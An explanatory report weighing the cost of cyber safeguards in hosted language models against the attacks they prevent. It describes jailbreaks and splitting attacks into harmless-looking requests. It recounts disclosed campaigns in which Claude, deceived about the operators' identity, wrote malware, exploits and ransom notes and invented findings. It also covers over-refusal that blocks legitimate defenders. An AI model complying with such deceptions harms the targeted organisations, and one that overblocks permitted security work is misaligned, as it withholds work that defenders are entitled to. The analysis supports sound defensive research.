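# Do cyber-misuse safeguards in commercial language models protect more than they cost defenders?

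## How cyber safeguards in language models work

Commercial language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series write and correct computer code. The same skill lets them find weaknesses in software and write exploits, which are code or procedures that take advantage of a flaw. Cyber safeguards are the measures developers take to keep customers from using a model for break-ins, theft or sabotage. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate software that blocks such requests, review past use, and set rules about who may use which model. They have tightened these safeguards as the models have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, in its "Critical" class for hacking ability for the first time (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them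 without a person guiding each step.

Most of these measures work only on hosted models, which run on their provider's servers. The provider receives every request and can block it, keep a copy of it or ban the user who sent it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer can train it to refuse, but users can train the refusals out, and once they have downloaded the model, no provider can block or monitor what they do with it.

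### Dual use and the work of defenders

Suppose an online shop shows each invoice at a web address that ends in the invoice number, and the programmer forgot to check that the invoice belongs to the customer asking for it. Anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's invoice. The shop's engineer has to read the code and notice the missing check before adding it, and a thief has to do the same before collecting invoices. Up to that point they have done the same work, and they could have typed the same words into a language model.

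Security people call a task "dual use" if it helps both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, so finding one can lead to a repair or a break-in. The word "my" is only the user's unverified claim that the code is theirs.

A request contributes more to an attack the further it goes beyond finding flaws. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades four versions of one request by how much they contribute. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing. Searching it for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for the flaws found is the main technical work of an attack. If the model also looks for live targets and runs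 the exploits against them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack. Defenders often have good reason to ask for working exploits, which show that a flaw is real and settle arguments about whether to fix it now.

Safeguards most often affect four kinds of defensive work. Vulnerability finding means looking for flaws before an attacker finds them. In penetration testing, staff or hired specialists try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to learn whether a real intruder could. Malware analysis means taking a hostile program apart to see what it does and how to detect it. Incident response means finding out what an intruder did, removing the intruder and repairing the damage.

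Providers restrict some kinds of security work more than others. Anthropic's guide to the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 sorts cyber requests into four categories, from benign to prohibited. Incident response and the reverse engineering of malware count as benign. Penetration testing counts as high-risk, and Anthropic expects to block it until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate. The company also wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, but is much less worried about searches for those they could. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, lists malware analysis among the tasks that classifiers may interrupt, although the guide categorizes that work as benign.

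### One request through the layers

The shop's engineer pastes the invoice page's code into a hosted model and asks it to find any flaws and write a short script proving that the worst one is real.

The model itself may decline a request. Developers usually write a detailed policy on what to refuse, then train the model on examples based on it, some written by people and some generated by machine. Whether the model refuses depends on the text of the conversation, including the user's stated purpose, which the model cannot verify. Wording can therefore affect the result. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage, with only the introductory words changed. All three models refused one request and complied with the other.

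Training has made refusals harder to get around. OpenAI tested its models on a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and providers do not rely on refusals alone.

The engineer's request also goes to a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, classifiers run on every request and can step in before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. They also check everything the model reads, such as files, web search results and stored memory. A script left behind by an intruder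 can therefore trigger a block when an incident responder uploads it. OpenAI has added classifiers that work from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

A classifier has no access to the engineer's employment contract, and nothing in the pasted code proves that the shop owns it. Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably infer intent from a request alone. They propose that developers instead judge the request's technical content, weighing how much it would help an attack against how much it would help a defence.

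If the classifier blocks the request, the engineer may still get an answer from a less capable fallback model. For cyber requests on Fable 5 and 5.1, the fallback is Claude Opus 4.8. The service reruns the request on Opus, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may set off the same block again because the original request is still part of the conversation. Anthropic uses the same mechanism in its biology safeguards and explains that the weaker model cannot give a malicious user as much help. The fallback makes a mistaken block less disruptive, but it has no more information than the classifier about whether the block was a mistake. Opus also has its own safeguards and may block the request too.

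Companies that call the model from their own software have to set up this switching themselves. If they don't, their program receives a response that Anthropic marks as a "refusal" in the category "cyber", and the task stops unless the program is written to handle refusals.

Providers also store traffic and search it after the model has answered, looking for patterns that no single request shows. An attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless, and a system that judges requests one at a time will miss the attack. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a 30-day retention period that Anthropic justifies partly by the need to catch abuse spread over many requests. Later review can use the account's history, which the classifier mostly lacks, but by then the user has the answers. The provider can still limit further damage by closing the account, though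 the user may open another. It can also keep the account open under tighter rules. OpenAI, for example, has its models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

Human review also depends on who runs the servers. Anthropic requires that people be able to review automated flags in its programme for security professionals. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to Claude, does not yet support this, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to certain customers with special data arrangements.

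The remaining layer controls who can use which model. By default GPT-6 Astra will review code for security but will not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The engineer would therefore probably get the first half of the request but not the second. Both companies run verified access schemes that loosen safeguards for users who have proved their identity and the security work they do, and both reserve some models for these users. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) introduced the newest of these models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. A company can also provide a model's output without giving users open access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that return a finished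 patch and do not let the user prompt the model for anything else.

Test results from OpenAI show the separate effects of a model's training and the system that screens its use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of requests for advanced cyber work, such as building exploit chains, and that the version for verified defenders answered 2%. OpenAI removes its screening system for those defenders, so the small difference suggests that the model's training caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, answered 95%.

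Verification supplies much of what the other layers lack. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and "under what authorization". A verification scheme can establish who the user is and require an organisation to promise to stay within its own systems. But the provider can't confirm from the conversation whether a given server or piece of code belongs to the user, or whether its owner agreed to a test, so it mostly has to take the user's word.

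### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate request that the safeguards refuse or block, and a false negative is a malicious request that they let through. One can think of a classifier as scoring how dangerous each request looks, with the provider choosing the score above which requests are blocked. To see what moving this threshold does, suppose 10,000 requests about security arrive, and 100 of them are malicious.

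| Threshold | Malicious requests blocked | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: block only what looks plainly dangerous | 70 | 30 | 200 |
| Low: allow only what looks plainly safe | 95 | 5 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold stops 25 more malicious requests and blocks 1,300 more legitimate ones, or 52 for each additional malicious request stopped. Even at the high threshold, nearly three-quarters of blocks affect legitimate users, because they far outnumber malicious ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate move toward a lower threshold. The company widened its safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

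To reduce both errors at once, a developer needs a system that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. That result covers harmful requests in general, and requests about hacking may well be harder to judge, since an honest request and a dishonest one can be word for word the same.

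False positives also affect people who do no security work. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a benchmark table in which Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 beside Mythos 5.1, its less restricted twin. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI also warns that its checks may interrupt work with no obvious link to security, including long-running AI agent jobs. Anthropic's billing rules are a further hint that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in some other areas. The company charges for some early refusals in the areas where its false positive rates are lowest, and it lists biology among them but not cybersecurity.

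Published error rates need careful reading because a provider may count false positives differently from its users. When a classifier stops a hired penetration tester from writing an exploit, it blocks legitimate work, which is a false positive by the definition above. Under Anthropic's policy for Fable 5, however, the block is correct. A provider could therefore truthfully report few false positives under its own policy while blocking penetration testers almost every time.

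### Being beaten and reducing harm

Whether someone can get past a safeguard is a separate question from whether the safeguard reduces the harm attackers do, though people who argue about safeguards often confuse the two. Red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf, mainly addresses the first question. With enough effort, someone can usually get past them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, so it aims to make jailbreaks hard to produce and limited in what they unlock. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unlock one behaviour, to universal ones, which unlock a whole class. When Fable 5 came out, security experts warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* that its guardrails might not be sufficient.

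A safeguard that some people can bypass may still reduce harm by adding days to an attacker's work, deterring less skilled attackers, or creating a record of blocked requests that leads the provider to the account. But if blocked attackers switch to another model, tool or account and do the same damage, which is called substitution, even a safeguard that nobody bypasses prevents little harm.

How much a successful jailbreak matters depends on its uplift, meaning what the model lets an attacker do beyond what other tools available at the time already allow. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone knew of it would have given an attacker something new and dangerous. The same jailbreak with the same output would score zero on Anthropic's severity scale today, because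 every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Supporters of strict safeguards argue that the strongest hosted models significantly help attackers, and that even imperfect barriers slow attackers down and expose them while defenders repair their systems. They think this protection justifies blocking some legitimate work, and that better classifiers and verified access can reduce how much is blocked.

Critics argue that serious attackers bypass the safeguards or switch to open-weight models, while most blocked requests come from defenders who follow the rules and work under time pressure. They say strict safeguards can leave defenders worse off by withholding the best tools from the people most likely to use them to fix vulnerabilities.

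## How to weigh attacks prevented against defensive work lost

Supporters and critics of strict safeguards disagree mainly about how much harm the safeguards prevent and how much defensive work they block. One calculation can represent both positions.

Net benefit = (malicious requests × share blocked × share of blocked attackers who find no substitute × harm per attack step) − (legitimate requests × share blocked × cost per block)

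The net benefit of the safeguards is the harm they prevent minus their cost to defenders, with both measured in the same unit, such as dollars. If the result is negative, the safeguards cost more than they save.

### What each term covers

Nobody has a reliable count of malicious requests. Providers can count all requests, but they count any malicious one they fail to recognise as ordinary. Operators of network intrusion detection systems have the same difficulty. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that putting a price on a detector's errors may require an estimate of how often unknown attacks occur.

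Developers measure the share of malicious requests blocked, usually on a prepared set of prompts. OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is one such figure. Real attackers can rephrase and try again, and a model's answer also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 150 real cybersecurity requests, with and without an earlier exchange. The models complied with ambiguous requests 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 81.0% after a conversation in which an earlier request had succeeded, and 57.8% after one that contained a refusal. A test that uses only single prompts doesn't show how much the rate varies with the conversation.

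*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests, using material from a student defence competition. But the refusal rate does not measure how much defensive work is lost, since a refusal may mean retyping a question or losing an hour while an intruder is still inside the network.

The share of blocked attackers who find no substitute is harder to measure, because those who switch disappear from the provider's records. That share depends on how closely open-weight models match the hosted model and how easily a banned user can get another account.

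The harm averted by blocking a single request is also uncertain. A blocked request is usually only one step in an attack, so the harm averted is the damage the whole attack would have done, multiplied by how much the block reduces its chance of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI is helping to make attacks faster and larger, but that its exact effect on the number of attacks is unknown. Recorded attacks may have risen partly because detection has improved.

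Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the harm from cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They modelled nine kinds of attack and asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change each factor for one of those kinds. The experts agreed much more closely on the chance of success than on the other three factors. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the AI systems they considered are a year old. Still, the four factors show that a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping any particular attack, for instance by slowing each attempt so that attackers make fewer.

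### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider receives one million security requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its safeguards block 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones, which gives 950 correct blocks and 49,950 false ones. To break even, a correct block must prevent, on average, about 53 times as much harm as a false block causes. If only one in five blocked attackers fails to find a substitute, only 190 of the correct blocks prevent any harm, and the ratio for those rises to about 263.

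The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are malicious:

| Malicious share | Correct blocks | False blocks | Break-even ratio if no attacker finds a substitute | Break-even ratio if four in five do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 5 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 53 | 263 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 49,995 | 526 | 2,631 |

Catching more attackers barely changes the ratio. With a malicious share of 0.1% and no substitutes, blocking every malicious request instead of 95% of them lowers the ratio only from 53 to 50. Halving the false positive rate while still blocking 95% lowers it to 26.

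Security researchers know this problem as the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the false positive rate is low, and the fallacy is to assume that most are real. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's time failed because they could not get the false alarm rate below about one in a thousand. In the example above, even a rate of one in a thousand would produce slightly more false blocks than correct ones.

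*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They considered this better than missing attacks because human analysts could sort through the alarms. That reasoning does not carry over well to language models, because a false block stops the user's work immediately and usually nobody reviews it in time to help, whereas a false alarm on a company network takes up an analyst's time while everyone else keeps working.

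The cost of each false block matters as much as the number of false blocks. Suppose an hour of a defender's time is worth $100. If each false block takes a minute to rephrase, the 49,950 false blocks cost about $83,000. The safeguards then break even if each correct block averts $88 of harm. If four in five attackers find a substitute, each block that stops one of the rest must avert $438. If each false block takes an hour of a defender's time, the total cost is almost $5 million, and the break-even figures rise to about $5,300 and $26,300.

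An hour lost during a live incident costs more than wages, because the intruder may still be copying files. Suppose 1% of the false blocks happen during incidents, and each lets an intruder do another $10,000 of damage. Those 500 or so blocks alone would cost almost $5 million, even if each of the others wasted only a minute. A provider could therefore halve its false positive rate and save defenders very little, if it mostly removed the blocks that wasted only a minute.

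The four factors from Murray and colleagues can be used to estimate the damage that safeguards prevent. Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $2 million a year. If safeguards cut the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 4%, the damage falls to $1.2 million. The $800,000 saved, which already accounts for substitution, is about $840 for each of the 950 correct blocks. That is well above the $88 per block needed to offset false blocks if each one wastes a minute of a defender's time, but well below the $5,300 needed if each one wastes an hour.

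A provider deciding whether to tighten its safeguards should compare only the additional correct blocks with the additional false ones. In the earlier table of 10,000 requests, the lower threshold produced about 16 false blocks for each correct one overall, but lowering the threshold added 52 false blocks for each additional correct one. Safeguards can be worth having even if the latest tightening did more harm than good.

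### Novices, organised criminals and state groups

Novices have the fewest alternatives to commercial models. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied AI use in 97,895 cybercrime forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and in a further sample that ran to July 2026. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. They turned to jailbreaking open models they could run themselves, but those were slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder for novices.

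They also found that novices gained little from AI. Ready-made attack scripts were more useful to them, and the people who benefited most from AI could already program. So blocking a novice often works but may not prevent much harm. The forums are imperfect evidence because people who use AI successfully for crime have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the study did not cover organised crime or state groups.

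Conditions may also have changed since the data ended. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The agency said the tools made attacks faster and cheaper but gave the typical attacker no new capability. Of the four factors, the number of attempts would have changed most.

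Organised criminals can pay for skilled staff, resold accounts and their own computers. State groups can do the same, and may also be able to steal or build a model. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) separates "opportunistic" attackers, whose numbers grow when access is easy, from "sophisticated" ones, who can look for substitutes when access is restricted. If a state already has an equally good model, restricting another one does not limit that state, but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that restriction then makes sense only if the misuse by others that it prevents and any irreversible losses it avoids together outweigh what defenders lose.

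The calculation therefore has to be done separately for each kind of attacker. The table below divides the 1,000 malicious requests from the worked example by attacker type, again with invented numbers, and assumes that safeguards block 95% of requests in each group.

| Attacker | Malicious requests | Share with no substitute | Harm per attack step | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 50% | $100 | $42,750 |
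| Organised criminals | 90 | 10% | $10,000 | $85,500 |
| State groups | 10 | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The total is about $128,000. Using only the averages for the whole population would give about $4.8 million, 37 times as much, because the attackers who do the most damage are also the best at finding substitutes. The total is also very sensitive to the last row. If 2% of the blocked requests from state groups had no substitute, the harm averted would rise by $190,000, more than the other two groups contribute together. That could happen when a hosted model is well ahead of every alternative.

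How much AI helps real attackers may not depend neatly on their skill. Murray and colleagues found that neither low-skilled nor highly skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI across their nine models.

### What a delay is worth

The formula counts an attacker as either stopped or not, but many blocked attackers are only delayed. A delay can still prevent harm if defenders use the time to patch the flaw the attacker wanted to use, since an exploit for that flaw no longer works on patched machines.

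Defenders have been repairing flaws quickly. In a speech prepared for November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). In such a period, delaying attackers by a few weeks could prevent a lot of damage if customers install the patches.

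Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders win this race. It concerns giving chosen defenders access to an AI model before its public release, but the same race takes place when safeguards hold attackers back.

Chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and T is the length of the early-access period in years. The average times are 1/μ and 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative baseline sets μ at 2.5 and λ at 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. If early access lasts one year, defenders have about a 70% chance of finishing before it ends and before attackers find a substitute.

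Commey also gives a much less favourable case, in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. The chance is then 11%, and making the period longer hardly improves it.

False positives can cancel out the time the safeguards gain. If blocks on legitimate work halved the defenders' rate in the baseline case, their chance of a head start would fall from 70% to about 51%. Commey recommends measuring separately how much misuse the safeguards deter and how much they slow legitimate work.

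The protection also weakens over time. Under the same assumptions, 39% of sophisticated attackers would still have no substitute after one year, and 15% after two. A provider that never loosens its restrictions will eventually block requests that attackers can easily take elsewhere.

*Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 post by the AI security company Irregular, applies this reasoning to individual flaws. A provider might refuse to write exploits for a flaw that has just become public, but allow them for older flaws that should already be patched on most systems. This targets the period when delaying attackers helps most, but that is also when defenders most need to test their systems.

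### Scoring requests by their content

A provider cannot run the whole calculation for every request, since it does not know who is asking or what they will do next. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, proposed a framework that estimates both sides from the technical content of the request. It has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out by complying? | None to nearly all |
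| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe is the harm, if the user means harm? | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise does a correct answer show? | Novice to over ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve the user's security? | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often do honest users ask for this? | Almost never to routinely |

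On the offensive side, the framework measures how much one answer would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much harm the attack would do. It estimates the increase from contribution and complexity together, since an answer helps more if it provides most of what the attack requires and the attacker would otherwise have needed an expert. If a request could support several different attacks, the provider can average the scores or use the worst case. On the defensive side, the framework combines the benefit of an answer with how often legitimate users need it. Complexity matters here too, because expert answers let less experienced defenders do work they otherwise couldn't.

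Linder and colleagues assess offensive use one answer at a time, but assess defensive use by its total across all users. They argue that a few capable attackers cause a disproportionate share of the harm, while the benefits to defenders add up over many ordinary requests.

The framework does not fix where to draw the line. It gives three sample policies, the strictest of which allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. One of the scored examples asks a model to review a company's DNS configuration, the records that direct people to its website and email, and to suggest settings that make forgery harder. Experts scored it as follows:

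- Offensive action contribution: none or almost none
- Offensive risk: medium
- Technical complexity: practitioner, or roughly three to ten years' experience
- Defensive benefit: significant
- Expected frequency: quite uncommon

Two of the policies allow the request, but the strictest refuses it because its risk is scored above low, presumably because a bad DNS change can do damage. The strictest policy therefore blocks a request that would make the company safer and would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many legitimate requests.

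The framework does not base refusals on stated intent, because an attacker can claim to be a defender. The two cloud-storage requests that differed only in their introductions therefore get the same scores: a meaningful contribution to an attack, moderate risk and limited defensive benefit.

Judging requests by topic also goes wrong, because defenders and attackers work on the same topics. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in the same category. Under their framework, the Windows request is low-risk, fairly simple and quite common among legitimate users, while the Cisco request is medium-risk, expert-level and uncommon. A provider could reasonably allow the first and refuse the second. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity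 Refusals in AI Agents* relies more on categories. It defines kinds of offensive tasks that AI agents should refuse and tests whether they do so under ordinary and adversarial conditions.

The five scores cover much of the cost-benefit formula, but they leave out how often malicious users make a given request. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this frequency later. Without it, a provider cannot tell whether a block will mostly affect attackers or defenders. The framework also has no direct measure of substitution. The complexity score partly stands in for one, since anyone can find simple information with a search engine. But that score does not depend on what AI models can do, so a request could keep its "expert" score long after a free model can answer it.

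Experts assign the scores, and Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* calls the framework a "structured synthesis of expert judgment, rather than objective measurement". Linder and colleagues report that the experts disagreed only slightly about how much a request contributes to an attack, but more about other dimensions, such as whether extracting data from a particular Windows password database requires a practitioner's skill or only an apprentice's. The experts estimated frequency from their own careers, and Linder and colleagues say that real usage data would probably be better. Providers have such data, but outsiders would have to trust their figures.

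To use the framework on live traffic, a provider would also need to train a classifier on the experts' scores, which would produce its own false positives and false negatives. Someone then has to choose the policy, and Commey points out that a private company weighs its profits against only the part of the harm it bears itself. Much of the harm from a false block likewise falls on the defender and its customers.

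Irregular's 2024 post lists options between answering and refusing, such as answering while monitoring the account or answering only after verifying the user. These can reduce the harm from mistakenly helping an attacker or refusing a defender.

Splitting a task into innocent-looking parts defeats the framework, as it does any system that evaluates requests one at a time. Suppose an attacker divides an attack into ten ordinary-looking requests, each with the same 5% chance of being blocked as a legitimate request in the worked example. The attacker then has about a 60% chance of getting all ten through on the first try, compared with 5% for the undivided request. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite a real case, GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They say providers also need controls that analyze many requests together.

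Taking the conversation into account helps only if the system can tell an attack split into steps from ordinary work. Yang and colleagues tested models on 75 requests, first directly and then after a neutral conversation that broke a task into steps. Compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, although nothing in the earlier conversation was malicious. Engineers routinely break their work into steps too. An attacker can put each piece in a new conversation or account, where the model cannot see the earlier pieces.

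## Attackers caught using hosted models

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two hacking campaigns in which attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run commands on a computer. In one, a criminal stole data and demanded money to keep it private. The other was GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Linder and colleagues cite. The attackers in both campaigns got past Claude's trained refusals, and Anthropic closed their accounts after noticing what they were doing.

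### The extortion operation

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal left ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Claude contributed to almost every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins, disguised malware as Microsoft software and sorted the stolen records. It then used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

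Anthropic gives no figure for how much of this operation ran without human involvement. The criminal supplied standing instructions, and Claude made many of the tactical decisions and some strategic ones, such as which data to take. Anthropic later compared the operation with GTG-1002 and described the humans in this earlier case as "very much still in the loop".

The published account includes no request that Claude refused. The criminal misrepresented the purpose of the work, and Claude collected passwords, wrote malware and drafted extortion demands. Anthropic's investigators found the operation through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning they searched for abuse rather than relying on an automatic alarm. They banned the accounts and passed technical details to partners. Anthropic started building a classifier for this kind of activity only after that.

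If the criminal had otherwise continued at the same pace, a ban that stopped them for one month would have spared about 17 organisations. This assumes they did not switch to another model, which Anthropic could not check after closing the accounts.

### The espionage campaign

GTG-1002 was a bigger, more automated operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

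The operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, at up to several operations per second. The operators mainly gave approval at a few points, such as before Claude used an exploit or took data out of the victim's network. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

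Anthropic does not list particular refusals in this case either. It acknowledges that the operators had to overcome Claude's training before the campaign could start, which they did by deceiving the model about who they were. After that, each task looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 because of the volume and sustained nature of its activity. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed open for days after detection. Evidence also suggests that the group had already given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network, so in those cases the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the bans.

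The campaign's low success rate is weak evidence that the safeguards worked. Most of the 30 targets may have avoided a breach because of their own defences, or because Anthropic interrupted the work. Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. More reliable models would remove that obstacle even if the safeguards stayed the same.

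### What banned users were doing

Anthropic has since published data on a larger group of 832 accounts, which it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified each user's requests using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques.

| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
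| Hiding or disguising code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, a stage at which a block can still stop an attack before it has a victim. The few who used Claude to move through a victim's network had the highest average risk scores. Technical skill did not predict risk well. After the researchers removed skill from the risk score, it correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

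The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to attackers asking for more help with live break-ins, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. It does not predict whether an attack would succeed, so successful attacks may not have increased by the same amount.

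The sample is also not representative of everyone Anthropic banned, because the researchers chose accounts whose activity was detailed enough to classify. An attacker who gave up after three refused requests would probably not have been included.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which it presents as the most notable rather than as typical misuse. The cases show how far the methods of GTG-1002 have spread. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. Another group, based in China and including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and ran a research programme that found more than a dozen possible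 previously unknown flaws in a month. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case. The bans of 2025 may have ended the GTG-1002 campaign, but Anthropic writes that the campaign's method has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that automates much of the same process.

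Google's findings are broadly similar. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to save time on reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. It had also found the first zero-day exploit (one for a flaw with no available patch) that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google said that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that finding it may have prevented this. If so, the protection came from finding the exploit, regardless of whether the model had refused any requests.

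OpenAI's 2025 disclosures are less alarming. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts that seem to have belonged to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Their users wanted help with password-stealing programs, software for controlling other people's computers, and ways to avoid detection. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company reported consistent refusals by its models and no evidence that they had given attackers new offensive abilities. That report is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest class for hacking ability. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly about scams and influence operations.

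### Stolen and resold access

To ban an attacker, a provider must be able to tell whose account it is closing, but attackers increasingly use accounts that belong to someone else. Companies that build Claude into their own software identify themselves with an API key, a long password that their programs send with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the company's expense.

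According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month in spring 2026 attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A third group, which was Russian-speaking, stole keys from an AI company and switched to using them for its own attacks.

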